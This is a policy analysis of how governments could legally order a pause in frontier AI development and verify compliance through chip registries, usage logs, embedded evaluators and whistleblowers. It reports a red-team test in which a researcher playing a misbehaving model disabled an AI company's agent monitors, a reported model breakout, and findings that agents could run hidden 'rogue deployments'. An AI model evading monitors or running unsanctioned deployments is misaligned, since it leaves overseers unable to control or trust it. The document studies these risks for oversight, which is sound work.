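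The government can also use its purchasing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal that includes a procurement gate, which would require developers to pass an assessment before selling to the government. The institute points out that the gate would constrain developers only to the extent that the testing agency could keep up with new releases. A company can also avoid the gate by giving up its federal sales, and keep training.

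A court could find that any of these routes lacks clear authority from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of vast economic importance. With roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to AI, a halt to frontier development would surely count as such a question. The best argument for acting anyway is that companies might comply for weeks before a judge ruled, as Anthropic did in June. Judges also often hesitate to overrule a president on national security. So the AI Futures Project may be right about the first few weeks, but a pause meant to last a year would be much harder to defend in court.

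### Promises that carry no penalty

So far the Trump administration has relied mainly on cooperation. It issued an executive order on voluntary vetting in June and drew up a testing framework in August, which it has not published. A White House accord followed in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. None of these measures carries a penalty for companies that don't comply.

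Companies cooperate partly because the administration has shown that it can cause them trouble. Hashim and colleagues think that a formal licensing system would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The current arrangement is quick, and the White House can change it as models change. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company is following an unpublished framework, and a company that feels wronged cannot request a hearing. The arrangement would also be a poor basis for a pause, because each company would lose money every day it paused and could not be sure that the government would act against a rival that kept going.

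### How the FRONTIER Act would halt a model

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the Secretary of Commerce express power to suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. Congress has moved quickly by its own standards. The bill was introduced on July 23, only seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

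The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk." Under the bill's definitions, that is a present or impending, foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control. OpenAI's July breakout caused far less harm than that. But the definition depends on risk, so the Secretary could have argued that the same agents might cause far more harm next time.

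The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws included the words "single incident" and that June's federal draft did not. The July draft added them, so a model that caused ten thousand small frauds might never qualify, however large the total loss.

The Secretary could order a halt before completing the case for it. Suppose she serves a provisional order on March 1. She needs only a preliminary determination, and she can skip advance notice if the danger is too close to allow it. The company has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it waits until the last day, she has until April 10 to decide, and the provisional order lapses on April 15. To continue the halt, she must issue a final order by then, with a written finding that explains the evidence. A final order issued on April 14 would last until July 13, about four and a half months after the halt began.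 She could then renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

Until there is a final order, the company could go to court only to claim that the law itself violates the Constitution. After that, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order would stay in effect during the suit unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

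Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, so the fine would add about 7% to OpenAI's compute bill. A company close to an important result might pay it. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for willful violations, which is up to ten years in prison. The attorney general could also obtain an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

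The power is strong against a single dangerous model but awkward to use for a general pause, because each order must name a developer and its models and describe the conduct that creates the risk. To pause all frontier development, the Secretary would need a case against every developer, including those whose models had done nothing alarming. The statute would give her little basis for an order if her concern was that the industry as a whole was moving too fast. An order would normally cover modified versions of a halted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would not cover an unrelated model that the same company trained from scratch, unless the Secretary added it.

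### Licenses and limits on growth

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, and two more proposals followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues compare all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (updated) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
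|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards |
| Limits on capability growth | No direct limits | No direct limits | The Commerce Department's testing unit may require them |
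| Sponsors | Trahan (Obernolte has not formally joined) | Senator Adam Schiff | Two Democrats and one Republican |

In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Licensing normally requires a company to show that its product is safe, whereas July's FRONTIER text requires the government to show that a model is dangerous. This difference matters a great deal when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with AI. But a license to release a model does not govern training, so a company that failed to get a license might still use the model to help build its next one.

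The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the rules that a pause or pacing would need. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Department's testing unit could make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Chips are an obvious input, so this wording could support Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on capabilities research or a minimum for external inference. The unit could also require set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It is less clear that the unit could set permitted growth at zero, because a company would argue that the power Congress gave it to limit growth does not include the power to halt it entirely.

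The draft has a separate emergency power to order a halt. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," and promises civil penalties and due process. Like FRONTIER's, this power seems to apply to one model at a time. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This liability could slow a careless company without an order, but only if the company expected victims to sue and win.

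### Eighteen months with only an emergency brake

SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary order halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress moved fast and passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might become fully able to improve itself in 2027. If Clark is right, the Secretary would have the power to stop companies during the most dangerous period but little ability to see what they were doing.

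The Secretary would have to learn about dangers from voluntary tests, whistleblowers, state regulators or an incident too big to hide. With no milder measure to try first, she might well wait too long, because ordering a company to stop is a drastic step to take on a suspicion. Or she might act on weak evidence and lose in court, which would make the next order harder. She could also be tempted to use repeated short halts as a crude way to control the industry's pace, but that would stretch a power meant for immediate danger.

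The delay would give the testing unit time to hire people, write standards and consult the public on them, and a court might throw out rushed rules. But a requirement to report chip use, large training runs and serious incidents could begin within a few months, and evaluators could start work before anyone had agreed on a safety standard. July's FRONTIER text has a milder version of the same problem. Its emergency power has no delayed start, but the regulator would have 180 days to write the main rules and companies would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks.

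### What Europe, Britain and the states can do

The EU has more power over AI models than the US does, at least on paper. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

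These powers concern the European market. The act exempts research and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, so the Commission would struggle to justify an order to stop a training run, especially one in Texas. The Commission could still use access to the market as leverage. If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, and a company at risk of having to withdraw its current model might offer a lot. But the company might also leave the European market and keep training models for other markets.

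California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. California officials might therefore be among the first to learn that a model had escaped its developer's control, but they would have no power under SB 53 to make the developer stop. The state could still ask a judge for an injunction under general law, such as public nuisance law, but nobody knows how a court would rule.

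The UK has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models. In an extreme case, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations to deal with an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare. These regulations can prohibit specified activities, but Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. It might stop a dangerous training run in London, but it would not apply to training in the US.

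### The charge that companies are writing their own rules

AI companies have also proposed laws. The clearest example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers before Politico published it in October 2026. Critics fear regulatory capture, where rules end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain.

Under that draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm of a block to the company, its users and the public, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The department could never set standards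 for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Hashim thinks the draft reads as if Anthropic's business interests won out over its concern for safety. The charge is serious because Anthropic has called for slowing frontier AI development, and its own bill might have made a slowdown harder to order. Hashim partly accepts a more sympathetic explanation, which is that Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Secretary because the administration had singled it out. Hashim also credits the draft with improving on FRONTIER's treatment of company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the draft's language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

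Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. Industry often prefers one national rule to many state ones, and it has a fair case, since a company cannot easily train a model in fifty different ways. Preemption is a problem when Congress replaces state rules with weaker ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called June's federal draft the best framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

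The narrower July bill would have overridden new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models, while leaving states most of their authority over how people use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation considered it unusually promising. The bill did not mention state orders to halt a model, whereas Anthropic's draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators in September wanted to combine preemption with a power to block unsafe models. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws.

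A rule that companies support can still be a good one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once publicly called for licensing powerful models. Licensing can protect an established company from newcomers, but it can also stop that company from releasing something dangerous. One way to judge a company-backed bill is to ask what it would let the government do to the company that backs it. Anthropic's draft does badly on that test. OpenAI's proposal is harder to judge because it would keep developers liable for severe harms, but the Institute for Security and Technology finds that it states this as a single principle and does not say how to turn it into a workable standard.

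### What companies would argue in court

A company that received a halt order would probably challenge it on several grounds, including free speech. It would cite cases such as *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government would answer that it was regulating what machines do, regardless of any message, and that the Supreme Court accepted a national security reason for the TikTok law. That answer would probably succeed for an order about chips, but an order that forbade researchers to publish or discuss better algorithms would be far more vulnerable. Chip rules alone would not restrict algorithmic progress, and the most direct way to restrict it is also the hardest to defend in court.

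Companies would also want compensation for idle chips. If a company spends $50 billion a year on compute and a pause leaves three-quarters of it unused for six months, the wasted capacity costs about $19 billion. The government's best precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, though it suggested that judges should be skeptical of a freeze lasting more than a year. A pause that lets companies keep serving customers would be easier to defend than one that shuts them down. Even if the companies won, the usual remedy would be money, so the pause could continue.

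To defend a pause order on due process grounds, the government could cite *Hodel* (1981), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to close dangerous mines immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. But a mine owner who asked for temporary relief was entitled to an answer within five days. July's FRONTIER text would give the Secretary 30 days, and she or an officer she picked would run the hearing on her own order. A company losing a month to its competitors would object that this process is too slow and not independent. A shorter deadline and an independent hearing officer would remove much of the objection with little loss of safety.

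Finally, companies could argue that Congress had given an agency too much of its power. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts have usually found this requirement easy to meet, and the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a telecommunications program in 2025. *Loper Bright* (2024) creates a more practical risk because it requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. If SAFE passed, a judge would decide whether "inputs" include chips and whether a limit on growth can be zero. Congress could settle both questions now by adding a sentence to the bill.

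### Could a president use a pause against enemies?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that this worry is reasonable. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

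The first ruling suggests that judges will question the motive behind a security label when they see signs of a grudge, but the second suggests that they may accept the label anyway if the statute is broad enough. A president could hurt a disfavored company far more by stopping its training than by banning it from military contracts, and rivals could catch up in the meantime. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, complains that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone, though its fear is understandable after this dispute.

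Supporters of a statute can reply that officials already exercise discretion with very little process. In June they decided company by company who could use new models. The July text of FRONTIER would require written findings, notice to Congress within three days and publication of final orders. It would also make its procedure the only way for any official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure.

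That last protection applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official's reason, so an official could avoid it by citing espionage or an unreliable supplier, and it would probably not have prevented the Pentagon's designation. The Secretary also would not need the agreement of the official in charge of AI security. Because judges could not hear most challenges to a provisional order, a company that believed it was being punished for its views might have to wait up to 45 days to argue that in court.

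Anthropic's draft would have guarded against the use of a halt to punish a company by requiring a judge's approval first, but a dangerous model could have kept running during the trial. Congress could instead let the Secretary halt a model for 14 days on her own authority and require a judge's approval for a longer halt. The judge could review classified evidence in private, as judges already do in surveillance cases. A general pause would need less of this protection because it would bind every frontier company equally, which would make it a poor way to punish one of them.

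## Checking that development has stopped

If the government ordered every frontier company to use all its compute for external inference, inspectors would have to find the chips, make the owners report what the chips are doing, check those reports, and investigate any discrepancies. The companies already hold most of the information inspectors would need, but a company that wanted to cheat would also control the records.

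### Listing the chips

A government could build a registry of AI chips because so few firms make them. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of modern AI chips at roughly 90%. The registry could start from sales records and require owners to report where their chips are and when they move or sell them. PauseAI wants governments to begin by listing every company and data center that has AI chips. The US has no such registry for chips inside its own borders.

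Inspectors could check the list in person by looking at a random sample of racks. Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in racks of 72, so 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks. If 5% of those racks were missing, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing rack, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05. If 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 racks for the same chance. Such a visit would reveal the size and layout of the data center but very little about the company's research.

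Many developers rent chips, so the registry would also need to cover cloud companies' large customers. A cloud company knows who pays for its chips but often doesn't know what those customers are running, and they value that privacy. A rule that applied only to customers renting more than, say, 1,000 chips would exempt nearly every ordinary business. Cloud companies would also have to find out who ultimately controls each account, since a developer could rent through several affiliates.

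Electricity records could help inspectors find undeclared chips. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts. Even 5,000 need 7 megawatts, as much as almost 6,000 average American homes. Utilities already meter such sites, and comparing their records with the registry would cost little. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, a threshold that a few hundred H100s would reach. But inspectors cannot tell from a power meter whether a chip is training a model or running one for customers.

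### Comparing the reports with other records

The software that assigns jobs to chips already logs who started each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. A pause order could require companies to preserve these logs and send the regulator a daily total for each purpose. This would take little effort, but the records are sensitive because a competitor could learn from a list of experiments which ideas a company finds promising. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to make public. The regulator would need to see this information but would not have to publish it.

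An inspector could then compare the logs with the company's bills to customers. Suppose a company reports that 90,000 chips served customers all day yesterday. If each chip can produce 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second, they could have produced 7.8 trillion. The bills show that customers received only 6.2 trillion, enough to occupy about 72,000 chips. The other 18,000 may have been waiting for the evening rush, working through unusually long documents, or doing research.

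The inspector would ask for the logs of those 18,000 chips, pick some jobs at random and have the company run them again to see whether the results match. If the gap remained, the inspector would then interview the engineers and examine the machines. The order should specify when the regulator can have unexplained chips switched off. Otherwise a company could answer questions for months while the jobs continued.

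None of this requires reading customers' conversations. Checking that a customer is genuine is more intrusive, but an inspector can usually start with the customer's name, payments and volume of use. A law firm's prompts may contain its clients' secrets, so the regulator should need a specific reason to read them.

### Checking the machines directly

Software attestation lets an inspector check what a chip is running without relying on the company's logs. A protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, measures the running program and signs a statement that the inspector can compare with a list of approved programs. Recent Nvidia chips support a form of attestation, but no regulator uses it to check what AI companies are doing. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would find such systems hard to break without tampering with the hardware in their own data centers,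 and it considers such tampering unlikely. Attestation could show that a chip is running an approved inference program, but not that the person using the program is a real customer.

The AI Futures Project also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove mathematically that a computation followed a rule without revealing the computation. These proofs would protect trade secrets very well, but producing them currently takes far too much extra computation for use across a frontier company's whole fleet of chips.

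Network taps measure the traffic on the cables between machines. Pretraining makes thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data continually, whereas chips serving customers exchange data mostly within their own group. A tap could therefore reveal a large training run that the logs omitted. A tap that copied the traffic could also expose customers' conversations, so a safer design would record only how much data moved and where. Taps are ordinary networking equipment, but installing and securing them across many data centers would be expensive, and nobody has tried using them to enforce a pause.

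AI models could do much of the reading. Suppose a company logs a million jobs a month. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 42 working years, while a model could sort them in days. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate jobs, people would have about 10,000 false alarms to review. The AI Futures Project notes that an AI auditor can also protect privacy, because the inspector can shut it down and wipe its memory afterward. But the regulator would have to choose whose model to use. A company's own model might be lenient toward it, and the company would object to a competitor's model reading its research logs unless the regulator ran that model on isolated machines.

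### How much a hidden 5% could do

No inspection will find everything, so officials need to know what a company could achieve with the chips they missed. Take 100,000 chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and suppose they sustain 40% of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

A hidden 5% of them, or 5,000 chips, would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. They would need 20 times as long to match the full run: 1,800 days, or nearly five years. Failing to find these chips might seem tolerable if a pause lasted only a year.

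A hidden 5% of chips is less tolerable when the chips are newer. Nvidia's B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of peak would perform 7.0 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A hidden 5% of them would take nearly five years to match that, but only 800 days to match the H100s' 3.1 × 10^26. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, they would match the H100s' total in 400 days.

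The size of the fleet matters even more. If a company had a million B200s, 5% would be 50,000 chips, enough to complete the original run in 80 days. Inspectors should therefore set their tolerance as a number of chips, adjusted for their speed, instead of a percentage.

The comparison also assumes that a company normally uses its whole fleet for one training run, which no company does. Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024 that final runs took 9.6% of research compute, and in Larsen and Dean's example research takes 64% of the fleet. If both figures held for one company, final runs would use about 6% of its fleet. The figures come from different years and the 64% is only illustrative, but they suggest that a company hiding 5% of its fleet could do nearly as much final training as it did before the pause.

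### What counting chips misses

As Carlsmith warns, better algorithms would make the hidden chips more useful over time. Suppose the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year. A run that began 18 months into the pause would then need only about a fifth of the original computation. The 5,000 hidden H100s could finish it in about 11 months, so the company would match the full run after about two and a half years instead of five. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

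Reinforcement learning is harder to spot than pretraining, because each attempt at a task can run on a few chips, far from the chips running other attempts. On a power meter or network tap, this can look much like running a model for customers. A series of small jobs might also stay below any reporting threshold.

Generating training data takes little compute. Suppose the 5,000 hidden H100s ran a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Even at 10% of their peak speed, they would generate about 19 trillion tokens in 90 days. Meta trained Llama 3, its leading model of 2024, on about 15 trillion. Much of the output might be useless, but the company could train on the best of it when the order ended.

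Finally, people can do research without a data center. Engineers could spend the pause designing experiments, and the AI coding tools still on sale could help them write the code. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more with AI assistance. Engineers could use a pause to prepare hundreds of experiments to run as soon as it ended.

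Inspectors who only count chips can miss an acceleration in AI development, as METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Someone monitoring only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have seen no sign of the acceleration. METR found it because its staff could examine internal records and question researchers.

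### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Early in 2026, before Amodei's September essay, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI agents. *Progress Report March* (2026) describes how a METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stand in for a model's written reasoning. An inspector who relied on a company's monitoring software would want someone to test it this way first.

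METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 for its assessment of the company's pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. If inspectors also needed 78 days to investigate a suspected violation, a 90-day halt would be nearly over before they finished.

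For a regulator, the most useful finding was the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but officials who saw only it might have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

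On October 15, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

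These redactions matter less for enforcing a pause than for public debate. METR wrote that readers of its heavily redacted November assessment had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," but a regulator could receive the full version in confidence. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality METR already uses for such material. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions reduce leaks, but they make it harder for an evaluator to ask a colleague at another company whether something looks suspicious.

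The larger weakness is that Anthropic granted this access and can take it back. Gyges (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* A bank cannot remove its supervisor, but Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. A statute could give evaluators a legal right to this access. Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation in November, and Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support them.

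### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access." The program that began in November is much narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible choices and welcomes the work, but thinks the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

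Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' controls during training, testing and internal use. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and plans another stress test of its monitors. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

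Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests under the conditions described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model, including its raw reasoning, but cannot publish results about it. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the list of recipients includes no government. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

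Limits on talking to staff would be especially damaging in a pause, because an engineer would be unlikely to report a secret training run if the company had to be involved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

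OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. All four assessors can be useful under these terms because they study how models behave, which OpenAI benefits from knowing. Enforcing a pause would be more adversarial. An evaluator checking whether OpenAI was secretly training a model would need to see all of its computing jobs, and OpenAI could no longer choose which run to show.

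Apollo Research itself argues for fuller access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which points out that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Such testing would also be too late to enforce a pause, since a company that broke the order might go months without a finished model to test.

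### Employees who report violations

Whistleblowers can reveal things that meters don't record, such as a manager's instruction to label research as customer work. A reporting channel costs very little to run. How well it works depends on how many people know about the violation and how safe they feel reporting it. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 5% chance of reporting it during the pause. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%, but with five people it is only 23%. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a project, so inspectors should not assume that someone will always report a large secret one.

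Companies have their own channels for reporting concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. An internal channel is useful when executives don't know about a problem, but not when they ordered it. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* therefore recommends letting employees report risks to public safety or national security directly to appropriate government offices, with protection from retaliation.

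California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose work involves assessing or managing such risks. It might not cover a data center technician who noticed that supposedly idle racks were running hot, and a report of forbidden training might not count as a report of catastrophic risk. A pause law should protect anyone who reports a violation of the order, including contractors and employees of cloud companies. To limit the risk to trade secrets, it could protect disclosures to a secure government office but not leaks to competitors.

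Inspectors could interview randomly selected engineers in private, with criminal penalties for lying, rather than wait for someone to come forward. Each engineer would then have a reason to speak before a colleague did, and anyone who reported something would be harder to identify because many others had been interviewed too.

### Would evaluators and harsh penalties be enough?

The AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough to check compliance with domestic rules, and that if penalties are harsh, interviews and whistleblower protections might even be enough. The table compares these tools with the others available.

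| Tool | What it shows | Cost | What it exposes | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud registries | Who holds or rents chips, and where | Low | Fleet sizes and large cloud customers | Private sales and rental records only |
| Power data | Where large sites are and how hard they run | Low | Very little | Yes, but not linked to chips |
| Usage logs | Which jobs ran, and on how many chips | Low | Research priorities and customer volumes | Yes, inside companies |
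| Embedded evaluators | What the work is for, and whether records are accurate | Medium | Potentially almost everything | Early programs at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Whistleblower channels | Hidden projects and instructions to cheat | Low | Whatever an employee discloses | Yes, with gaps in legal protection |
| Software attestation | Which program a chip is running | Medium | Little | In recent chips, but not for enforcement |
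| Network taps | How data moves between machines | High | Customers' data, if badly designed | Equipment only |
| AI-assisted auditing | Suspicious jobs among millions | Low to medium | Little, if the inspector wipes its memory | In early use |

The claim is convincing for a large secret training run at a known company. Such a run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, appear in the logs or leave a gap in them, and involve enough people that one might well talk. Evaluators would also cost little compared with the computing they monitor. A team of 20 at $500,000 per person would cost $10 million a year, or 0.02% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026.

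But the evaluators would need much better terms than they have today. They would need the right to enter any site, read the scheduling logs and internal messages, and speak to any employee alone, and they would have to report to the regulator without needing the company's approval. They would also need the skill and independence to use that access well.

The penalties might also have to be harsher than those in current bills. Suppose 90 days of secret development would be worth $5 billion to a company. The July FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day would come to $900 million, so cheating would be profitable even if the company were certain to get caught. If inspectors had only a 50% chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. The act's prison terms would help, because the executives facing prison would receive only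 a small part of the $5 billion.

Evaluators at the known frontier companies would also miss a company nobody had thought to inspect. Few firms have enough chips to matter, but a startup could rent them, and a pause would give investors a reason to fund such a startup. The government would still need the registries and power data to find it. Evaluators would be the best tool available for detecting a small amount of hidden reinforcement learning, or engineers who spend the pause thinking up better algorithms, but they would probably still miss a good deal.

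Penalties are also limited because they deter people, not AI models. METR's progress report says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, but expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. A company could therefore order its staff to obey the pause and believe they had, while agents used its chips for something else. Inspectors should check what supposedly idle chips are doing, even at companies they trust.

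## Staffing the regulator, and what limited expertise does

Enforcing a pause requires people who can read job logs, question engineers and check idle chips. Most people who could do this well already work for AI companies or could earn far more there than in government.

CAISI, the US agency most likely to oversee a pause, receives $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Employing 20 evaluators at $500,000 a year each would use CAISI's entire budget. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, so it spends $10 million on compute in less than two hours on average.

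| | Annual budget | Staff | Pay for technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | Very small | Basic salary capped just under $200,000 in most cases |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Up to about £145,000 |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, across all its tasks | From roughly €50,000 plus allowances |
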